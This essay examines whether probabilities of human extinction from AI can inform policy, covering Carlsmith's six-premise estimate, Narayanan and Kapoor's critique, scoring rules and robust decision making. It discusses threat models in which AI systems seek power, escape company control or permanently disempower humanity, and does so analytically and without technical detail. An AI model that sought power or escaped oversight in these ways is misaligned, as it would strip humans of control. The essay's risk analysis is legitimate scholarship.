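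This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one-off events can't have useful probabilities. An impeachment of Biden would have been one-off too. The trader needs a forecaster who has answered many questions, but the same question doesn't have to come up twice.

The reply is weaker for human extinction. We can't check calibration on extinction questions, and good forecasters haven't converged: in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned experts gave a probability of 20% and the sceptics 0.12%. We can check whether forecasters update sensibly on news, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about which news is bad. Alexander, who puts the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%, accepts that people should hold such probabilities more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment. He thinks a probability is still the best way to state a lightly held opinion.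 His third argument therefore shows that a probability for a one-off event can be a reliable forecast, but it doesn't show that a probability of human extinction is reliable.

### Multiplying premises

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to break it into steps. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

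| By 2070, given the premises above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
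| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The multiplication is valid only because each figure is conditional. The 40% in the fifth row, for example, is his probability that AI will disempower humanity in a world where AI systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas and people have failed to prevent it.

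He calls the result a lower bound, since AI could seize power without all six premises being true, and would add a percentage point or two for this. A more serious worry is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the answer. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give catastrophe more than 53% if she breaks it into six steps. If she instead lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, the 53% limit applies to survival, and she must give catastrophe at least 47%.

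*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a complaint of this sort. It argues that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how to avoid catastrophe biases everyone towards low estimates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. Replying to comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith granted that splitting a claim raises such questions, but said that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true at once. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to 4.6%. He admits this wasn't much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

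Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. Their agreement is less impressive because both men used the same premises, and Shah called the differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. But by comparing their numbers, he could identify the main disagreement, which was that he was more optimistic about possible remedies. That would have been harder if both had only called the risk "significant".

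The total is very sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't publish new probabilities for the premises, but quite small increases would have been enough. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. The revision shows that he was willing to change his number, but without the new probabilities readers can't tell which part of the argument he had changed his mind about.

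Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for him to "forecast" in the sense that matters to prediction markets. He is right, since no judge could say exactly when one kind of system is "much harder" to build than another. But he has made a forecast in the broader sense, because someone who puts the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 above 10% can't consistently plan as though it won't happen.

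### Weighing world-models

Carlsmith also doubts the picture as a whole. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for this, hazily, in his figures. Another approach is to explicitly weight competing world-models. A world-model is a connected set of beliefs about how AI and society work that leads to expectations about many events.

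Suppose Ann takes two world-models seriously. In the first, AI systems soon outgrow human control, and catastrophe is 80% likely. In the second, AI spreads slowly and people correct its faults as they appear, and catastrophe is 1% likely. She gives the first a 20% chance of being right and the second 80%. Her probability of catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168

or 16.8%. This is the figure she should use if she has to act today and can learn nothing more. It doesn't mean that she thinks the danger is moderate. Neither of her models puts it anywhere near 16.8%, and she thinks it four times as likely as not that the right answer is 1%.

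A patient may be in the same position. If he has a 20% chance of having a disease that kills 80% of sufferers, and otherwise has one that kills 1%, his chance of dying is 16.8%. An insurer may need only that number, but his doctor will want to find out which disease he has.

About 95% of Ann's figure comes from the first model, so her figure depends mostly on the weight she gives that model. If she halves that weight, her figure falls to 8.9%. If she decides instead that catastrophe is impossible in the second model, it falls only to 16%. The weights don't come from either model. Alexander says people have to use informal reasoning to decide how far to trust each model, and this seems unavoidable. Ann's weights also add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for models nobody has thought of.

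The figure also doesn't show what would change Ann's mind. Suppose her first model gives a 60% chance that an AI system will escape from a company's control in the next five years, and her second gives 20%. Suppose also that an escape is evidence about which model is right, but doesn't alter the chance of catastrophe within either. If a system escapes, Ann should raise the first model's weight to 43% and her probability of catastrophe to about 35%. If none does, she should lower that probability to about 10%. Ben starts with the same p(doom) as Ann, 16.8%, but he has only one model, in which escapes have no bearing on catastrophe. He stays at 16.8% whether or not a system escapes.

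### Numbers without data

Weights like Ann's are easy for critical rationalists to attack. They follow Popper in holding that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then criticise them. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani says that a number measures only the speaker's feeling of confidence unless real or simulated data constrain it. He isn't defending the idea that probabilities are frequencies. He researches Bayesian methods, which update probabilities as data come in, and thinks they are better than frequentist ones in many ways.

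Masrani takes his example from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord starts from his reading of the overall expert view, which is that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and that the chance is 0.00001%. A heckler then calls them both fools and says the chance is over a thousand times greater than one in two. Masrani argues that people can make up any number and defend it this way, so nobody learns anything from the exchange.

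The rules of probability exclude the heckler's number, since no chance can exceed 100%, but they allow 0.00001%. The betting test is more useful here. If Masrani's imaginary expert means what he says, he should be willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 million if such AI arrives this century. He would surely refuse, which would show that 0.00001% wasn't his credence. So Masrani's objection does apply to calling a stated probability a forecast when its author wouldn't act on it. People probably wouldn't act on some of the p(doom)s they offer at parties.

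Masrani could reply that even a sincere bet shows only how confident the bettor feels. De Finetti would have agreed without seeing this as a problem. "It will rain tomorrow" also expresses the speaker's confidence, but it is still about tomorrow's weather.

A strong remaining objection is that Ord's credence may be unreliable. Even if he reports it honestly, other people need a reason to adopt it. Alexander compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of catastrophe to citing climatologists on global warming. Neither citation is an argument, but each points to arguments that convinced someone who knows the subject. The comparison is weaker because AI experts don't agree with one another as climatologists do. When informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, citing one of them gives us little reason to adopt it until we have read the arguments. Masrani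 also denies that superforecasters' success supports Ord's estimate. He thinks they do well because they are good at catching their own errors, and that their skill doesn't make a number somebody else has made up more reliable.

Masrani thinks we can make decisions without such numbers. In an older essay, Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer is approaching, and argued that putting the military on alert, but not the banana plantations, implies a judgement about what the aliens are likely to do. Masrani replies that the president thinks of options and criticises them, and drops the idea of alerting the plantations because it would achieve nothing. This method has the advantage of encouraging people to look for new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, Masrani asked if he could go part-time or take a leave of absence, instead of comparing the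 value of staying with the value of leaving. The notes to Chugg and Masrani's episode quote Michael Story making a related point about pandemics, that officials want an explanation of how a virus will spread and what they can do about it, as well as a percentage.

None of this requires anyone to give up probabilities, and it's hard to see how criticism could replace them entirely. The only reason alerting the plantations would achieve nothing is that the aliens probably haven't come for the bananas. Masrani believes that the risks of AI call for action, because his initial decision to do nothing didn't survive criticism from Yudkowsky, Alexander and others. But suppose he had to divide a fixed budget between AI and pandemics. Both causes would survive criticism, and his advice in such cases is to keep criticising until one option is left. Eventually he would have to judge that one danger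 was more likely than the other, or easier to reduce. He could express that judgement in words instead of numbers, and a government might reasonably decide that it was too unreliable to base policy on. It would still be a forecast, and we would want to know whether "more likely" meant slightly more likely or a hundred times more.

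## The case that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI because so little evidence supports them. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They accept that the estimates are forecasts, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They also don't mind researchers making the estimates or companies acting on them. They call their objection empirical and accept that better evidence could in theory answer it.

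The argument became topical again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay that year as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They added that they weren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

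### The search for a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if officials make people give something up because of a probability, they must be able to explain where that probability came from. This is a higher standard than the one for published odds on the Kentucky Derby, which need no explanation because nobody has to act on them.

The most familiar way to justify a probability is to cite past frequencies. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. These drivers are a reference class, the past cases treated as similar enough to supply a frequency for a new one. No class is uniquely correct. The insurer could use everyone in the same city or only people of the same age with the same kind of car, but the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events.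 Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so before, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

For human extinction from AI, the possible reference classes give estimates that are much further apart. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Every other human species has died out, perhaps partly because of ours, which suggests a far higher chance. No invention has ever killed everyone, which suggests a chance near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor consider similar reference classes and argue that none helps answer the most important questions, whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

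Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the difference between extinction and car insurance is one of degree. If so, "there is no reference class" is an overstatement, and the problem is that there are several poor ones and little evidence for choosing between them. Governments already face other risks of this kind, such as nuclear war, an example Molly Hickman gave in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that she wrote while working at Metaculus. She cited James Acton, who said that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today is about as hard as forecasting the 2024 American presidential election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton thinks people should try anyway. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, mentions two sets of skilled forecasters who disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a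 nuclear war.

Nobody argues that governments should have no policy on nuclear war, but governments don't need a probability to justify one. They can point to weapons that everyone agrees exist and to what happened at Hiroshima. People who want governments to restrict AI have no comparable evidence, so their case depends more on the probability.

### Asteroids, terrorists and theories

A forecaster with no useful frequencies may still have a theory. A poker player can calculate her chance of a flush without any record of earlier games. If she can see six cards, four of them hearts, and has one card to come, then 9 of the 46 unseen cards are hearts and her chance is about 20%.

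Asteroids are the one extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor think we can estimate properly, by combining data with theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts falls with their energy in a regular pattern, which astronomers can extend to impacts larger than any they have seen. Separately, they use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate roughly how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe, by raising enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and ruin agriculture worldwide.

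Extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction requires a reason to expect the pattern to continue, as well as data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal applies the same extrapolation to terrorism. Researchers have catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear pattern in which larger attacks are steadily rarer. Extending that trend line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the estimate extends it by a further factor of about ten million. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied a good deal during the 50 years. We have physical reasons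 to expect the pattern for asteroids to continue, but we know of nothing about terrorists that would keep the line straight.

AI is more like terrorism, with much less data. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. They consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the assumptions don't address whether anyone would lose control of the AI. Harford describes a newer project, involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. We can observe the smaller losses, which might help us estimate the chance of larger ones. But if the main danger is that a future system will escape human control, accidents with today's systems could come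 from a different process, and then we couldn't extrapolate from them however much data we had.

### Judgements that citizens can reject

Without frequencies or a theory, the forecaster has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the estimates of a pessimistic expert and an optimistic superforecaster could differ by a factor of 100 or more. They found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. Participants speculated, much as anyone could, that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill us by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

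Judgements like these can depend heavily on how a question is worded. titotal quotes a survey by the same institute in which college graduates, asked for a percentage, gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times smaller. Neither median looks absurd on its own, but at least one must be wrong by a huge factor. The respondents weren't trained forecasters, so experts may not be as easily swayed.

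Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but there is no comparable test for extinction forecasts. Some of the biases titotal lists would push estimates down, such as the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such biases exist but find the arguments for them less persuasive. They don't discuss them because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof.

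They derive this burden from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which are AI models that anyone can download and run. People who benefit from these models would have to give them up, and no official could show those people that the risk was 10% rather than 0.01%.

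The principle counts most against a bare number, such as the average answer in a survey of AI researchers. An official who relied on an argument like Carlsmith's could explain each premise to the public. Some reasonable people would reject the premises, but reasonable people also reject the case for many taxes and drug laws. Companies may be imposing a controversial belief too. If they keep building more powerful AI, everyone else has to live with the danger because the companies believe it is acceptable, and reasonable people can reject that belief. We generally let people speak or publish unless someone can show that they will do harm, but we expect anyone who wants to open a nuclear power station to show that it's safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof depends on treating AI more like speech than like nuclear power.

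### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a probability the forecaster can't explain, because skill at one kind of question need not extend to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing for them. Another obstacle is the long wait to learn whether a forecast was right. Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers may get around this delay, but it doesn't supply a reference class of similar past events.

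Their most original argument concerns tail risks, which are very unlikely but would do enormous harm. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction from AI a 1% chance, another gives it a one-in-a-million chance, and the first has the better track record. They argue that the better track record is no reason to prefer the first forecaster's number, because someone can hugely overstate rare dangers and still score well on everything else.

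Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a chance of 1 in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and F and G answer different sets of questions. They estimate that each forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95% chance of the better average score. (These figures leave out constant factors, which would raise them to about two billion and two trillion.) Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect such overestimates from track records.

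The huge numbers result mainly from giving F and G different questions. On about 99 questions in 100, the true probability is above 1%, so F and G would report it equally well. Their scores on these questions still differ by luck, because one of them may get more questions on which the unlikely outcome occurs. This difference is much larger than the tiny effect of G's habit. If F and G answer the same questions, they get identical scores on those 99, so the luck cancels out.

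The calculation for the logarithmic score is short. Let *e* be G's floor, here 0.01, and let *p* be a true probability below it. If the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is smaller than G's by about *e* − *p*. If it does happen, F's penalty is larger by ln(*e*/*p*). F's expected advantage on such a question is therefore about

(*e* − *p*) − *p* ln(*e*/*p*)

Averaged over all questions, including the great majority where the advantage is zero, this comes to *e*²/4. The variance of the difference is also about *e*²/4, nearly all of it from the rare cases in which an unlikely event happens. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the total expected advantage must be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so the number of questions is

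1.645² × (*e*²/4) ÷ (*e*²/4)² ≈ 10.8/*e*²

When *e* is 0.01, the number is about 108,000. It falls to 10.8/*e*, or about 1,100, if every question has a true probability below 1%, because none of the questions is wasted. The same method gives the figures for the Brier score.

| Questions that F and G answer | Needed with logarithmic score | Needed with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets, all probabilities (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
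| The same set, all probabilities | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same set, only probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

These figures assume that the total difference in scores follows a normal distribution, which is only roughly true. Among 1,100 questions with true probabilities below 1%, we should expect only five or six events, and a single very unlikely one can worsen F's score considerably. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives F about a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,100 questions, and F needs nearly 1,400 to reach 95%.

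That is still a lot of questions for one person, but a forecasting platform could ask them. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unconnected events whose true probability is 1 in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that, so the result would favour a rival who had said 1 in a million by a factor of about 20.

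So testing can reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers, but the objection about reference classes remains. The 300 questions would have to be about things like dams bursting or heads of state dying in office. A forecaster who answered all of them sensibly might still be badly wrong about AI, because the mistake could lie in her beliefs about AI rather than in how she handles small probabilities.

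Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that, because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so severely, a forecaster who is unsure does best to report a figure from the high end of her range. This isn't quite right, because under a proper scoring rule the best report is the average of the range, but the average can be much higher than the middle value. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report about 3.4%, even though she thinks the right figure is probably 0.1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor note this in a footnote and suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we mean by her true belief. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention would still need the average, as Ann did with her two world-models.

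### From a probability to a policy

Officials may not know what to do with an extinction probability. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would expect from a techno-optimist. They think experts are putting precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers are then converting those numbers back into vague fears.

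Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about the numbers being used properly. The standard method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the policy with the highest total. Gowers (2026) gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has set up an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Some people also count everyone who might be born in the future, and then almost any probability above zero makes preventing extinction the world's first priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost.

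A reader of AI as Normal Technology answered that many people who fear AI think the probability is high, so they don't need Pascal's reasoning. The reader added that small probabilities often matter, and that we wouldn't accept a critical part in a nuclear power station with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

The least certain number in Gowers's example is the 0.1%, and a p(doom) doesn't supply it. Another reader explained why by comparing AI with asteroids. We can estimate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, then ask how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no similar baseline, because only people's actions create the danger, and the companies that build AI also try to make it controllable so that they can sell it. The reader concluded that extinction probabilities are useless, which goes too far, because a forecaster could give one probability if a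 government adopts a policy and another if it doesn't, although a person's p(doom) alone gives neither.

### Hickman's reply

Hickman thinks the value for policymakers lies mostly in identifying what might come before a catastrophe, and less in the exact distribution of people's estimates. She doesn't claim that anyone has a reliable p(doom). She also makes the familiar argument that numbers are clearer than words. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor talk about policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which is a vague description of a probability.

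In her best example, a sceptic gives extinction from AI a 1 in a million chance and a worried person gives it 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks this has a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person thinks it has an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. We learn what each of them expects and which piece of news would bring their estimates closer together.

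The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance after it, she must already give extinction at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is ten times what she said. This mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have noticed the contradiction if she had said only that extinction was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

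Hickman also defends forecasts that keep changing, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a sign of unreliability. In the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, newspapers carried confident articles saying that it wouldn't happen. Metaculus's combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that this is impressive and still doubt forecasts of extinction from AI. Forecasters of the invasion could watch troops gathering at the border, knew of many earlier invasions, and found out within weeks whether they had been right. Nobody knows what the equivalent of the troops would be for extinction from AI, so a rising p(doom) could reflect better information or a change of mood.

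Her remark about asteroids is harder to answer. Scientists can make a rigorous case that an asteroid is very unlikely to destroy us, but that doesn't mean asteroids deserve more money than AI. A government that funds only the dangers it can measure treats the others as if their probability were zero.

### Uncertainty in both directions

AI Futures Project similarly argues that it would be paradoxical to respond to great uncertainty by acting as if safety were certain. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought the new coronavirus would probably not cause the worst scenarios because most alarming extrapolations fail. Something could still have stopped the virus, but the conditions for a pandemic were already in place. The group admits that it could be accused of cherry-picking, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing.

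Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should do something about AI risk, and in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about. But in the 2024 essay, they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader would support policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

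If estimates of 10% have no foundation, neither do estimates of 0.01%, so someone who opposes restrictions because the risk is low relies on a probability just as much as someone who supports them because it is high. I don't see a good answer to this in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay. They can still oppose restrictions because of the burden of proof, or because restrictions would do more harm than good at any level of risk. The second reason is more promising, and they developed it in later work.

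### Policies for a range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They want governments to prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be false, because people with different world-models are unlikely to agree on the danger. Their proposals centre on resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Governments could set up early warning systems, require companies to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire more people who understand AI, and would have little reason to regret these measures whether AI proved uncontrollable or no worse than the internet.

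They don't follow this standard entirely. They also recommend that governments "cautiously pursue" measures such as encouraging open models, which spread power more widely but which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. These measures help under one world-model and could do great harm under another, so anyone who recommends them, even for now, has to think the second fairly unlikely.

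Their approach resembles robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. Planners have used it to manage water supplies when nobody knows how much rainfall will change. They test each plan against many possible futures, without first agreeing on which is most likely, to find the conditions under which it fails. They then look for a plan that does tolerably well in most of those futures. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for that future would have.

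In this example with invented numbers, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A resilience programme reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fifth and brings other benefits that exceed its cost by 1 unit. A restriction on AI development reduces the probability by three-fifths but costs 50 units. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

| Probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing | Do nothing | Resilience | Restriction |
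|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | −0.2 | 50.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 79 | 90 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 799 | 450 |

Resilience is better than doing nothing in every row, so a government can adopt it without settling on a probability. This is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. But whether the government should go further depends on the probability, because restriction is better than resilience only if the probability is above about 1.3%. A planner who wanted to keep the largest possible regret small would choose restriction, because its regret is never more than about 51 units, while the regret from resilience reaches 349 in the bottom row. If the planner excluded 10% as too far-fetched, resilience would be the clear choice. Hickman asked Narayanan and Kapoor which range of risks their policies were supposed to cover, and the choice between resilience and restriction here depends on that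 range.

They could avoid this by denying that restriction reduces the risk. If restriction raised the probability by a tenth, it would be the worst choice in every row. They give reasons why it might backfire. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful AI, many services will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and a leak or a cheaper training method would catch everyone unprepared.

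*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a restriction needs more justification if it guards against harms that haven't yet happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. It recommends that governments instead screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, though it concedes that American governments have been bad at this sort of work. It also argues that restrictions would provide little extra time, since openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones.

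These arguments are more convincing against limits on who may build powerful AI than against limits on how powerful anyone's AI may be. An international agreement to stop at a certain level wouldn't concentrate power in a few companies in the same way. It might be impossible to enforce, but people can investigate that now. They can measure how far open models lag behind private ones and how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and they can test whether inspectors could find the data centres used to train one.

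## The case for predicting an outcome without its date

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international limit of this kind soon, but they won't say when superintelligence will arrive. They see no conflict between these positions because, in their view, the date of a new technology is nearly always hard to predict, even when its arrival and effects are easy to predict.

### Ice, lotteries and chess

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from the book's introduction. If you buy a lottery ticket, nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you almost certainly won't win. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will have melted. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book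 review* explains that the book treats human extinction in the same way, as a predictable end to an unpredictable process. Similarly, when a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster, we can't predict the moves or the length of the game, but we know who will win.

In these examples, the result hardly depends on the details we don't know. Almost every way the molecules could move ends with melted ice, and almost every ticket loses. We have good grounds for both claims, because people have watched a lot of ice melt and we can count the possible tickets. Chess ratings summarise many earlier games, and a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 points in 100 games. If we knew nothing about either player, the winner would be as hard to predict as the length of the game.

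Yudkowsky and Soares apply the distinction to inventions in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the book's online material. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to see that nuclear chain reactions were possible, and in 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He couldn't have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. AI forecasters have done no better with dates. Metaculus's combined forecast for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 a year later and 2033 the year after that. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it's a long way off.

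### Two lines that cross

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue written in 2021, gives the fullest argument for separating the date from the outcome. It begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in real life predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec estimated that the human brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and worked out when supercomputers would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, almost on schedule, but human-level AI didn't follow.

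Yudkowsky says that Moravec needed three quantities and had only one, the growth of computing power. He didn't know how quickly people would learn to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind. He also didn't know how much computing power AGI would need at each stage of that learning. But we do know that available computing power rises and that the amount required falls as people learn more, so at some point there should be enough to build AGI.

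A rising line and a falling line can both level off before they meet. This is less of a worry here because the human brain shows that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. The argument also assumes that people keep trying. With those provisos, "AGI eventually" looks like a fair example of an easy call.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The blog's 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that she underestimated the growth of effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. She expected it to multiply by about 3.6 each year, but it multiplied by about 10.7. Most of the error came from efficiency, the part she said she had researched least.

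As a rough calculation, suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020. If effective computing power grows steadily by a factor of 3.6 a year, developers would reach that level in about 22 years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, they would reach it in about 12. Using the wrong growth rate can therefore shift the predicted date by a decade, but developers would reach that level at either rate.

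The same history is evidence against Yudkowsky's stronger claim that we can learn almost nothing from estimates like Cotra's. According to Astral Codex Ten, a later version of her model, with corrected growth rates, gives a date of about 2030. That is close to what many people in the field now expect, though nobody knows yet whether they are right. Yudkowsky had expected new methods of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten, no change that large has happened. He does seem to have been right that Cotra's median was too late.

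So far, though, this argument supports only the claim that people will build AGI. *Book review* relays the book's point that one kind of easy call starts with noticing that the laws of physics seem to allow something. They also seem to allow a superintelligence that leaves people alive. If people eventually build whatever is possible, they will eventually build both that kind and the kind that doesn't, and whether people survive depends on which comes first.

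### Two yearly chances

A small model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that AI causes an existential catastrophe. There is also a chance *c* of a safe exit, in which people put the danger behind them for good, perhaps through a lasting ban or a reliable way of making superintelligence safe. Either event ends the process. If neither happens, the same chances apply the next year. The chance that catastrophe comes in year *n*, after *n* − 1 years in which neither happened, is

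(1 − *h* − *c*)^(*n* − 1) × *h*

Adding this up over all years gives the chance that the process ends in catastrophe:

*h*/(*h* + *c*)

This is exact if the two events can't happen in the same year, and close enough otherwise as long as both chances are small.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe, *h* | Yearly chance of safe exit, *c* | Chance of ending in catastrophe | Years until one or the other is more likely than not to have happened | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
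|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 75% | 173 | 3% |
| 3% | 1% | 75% | 17 | 25% |
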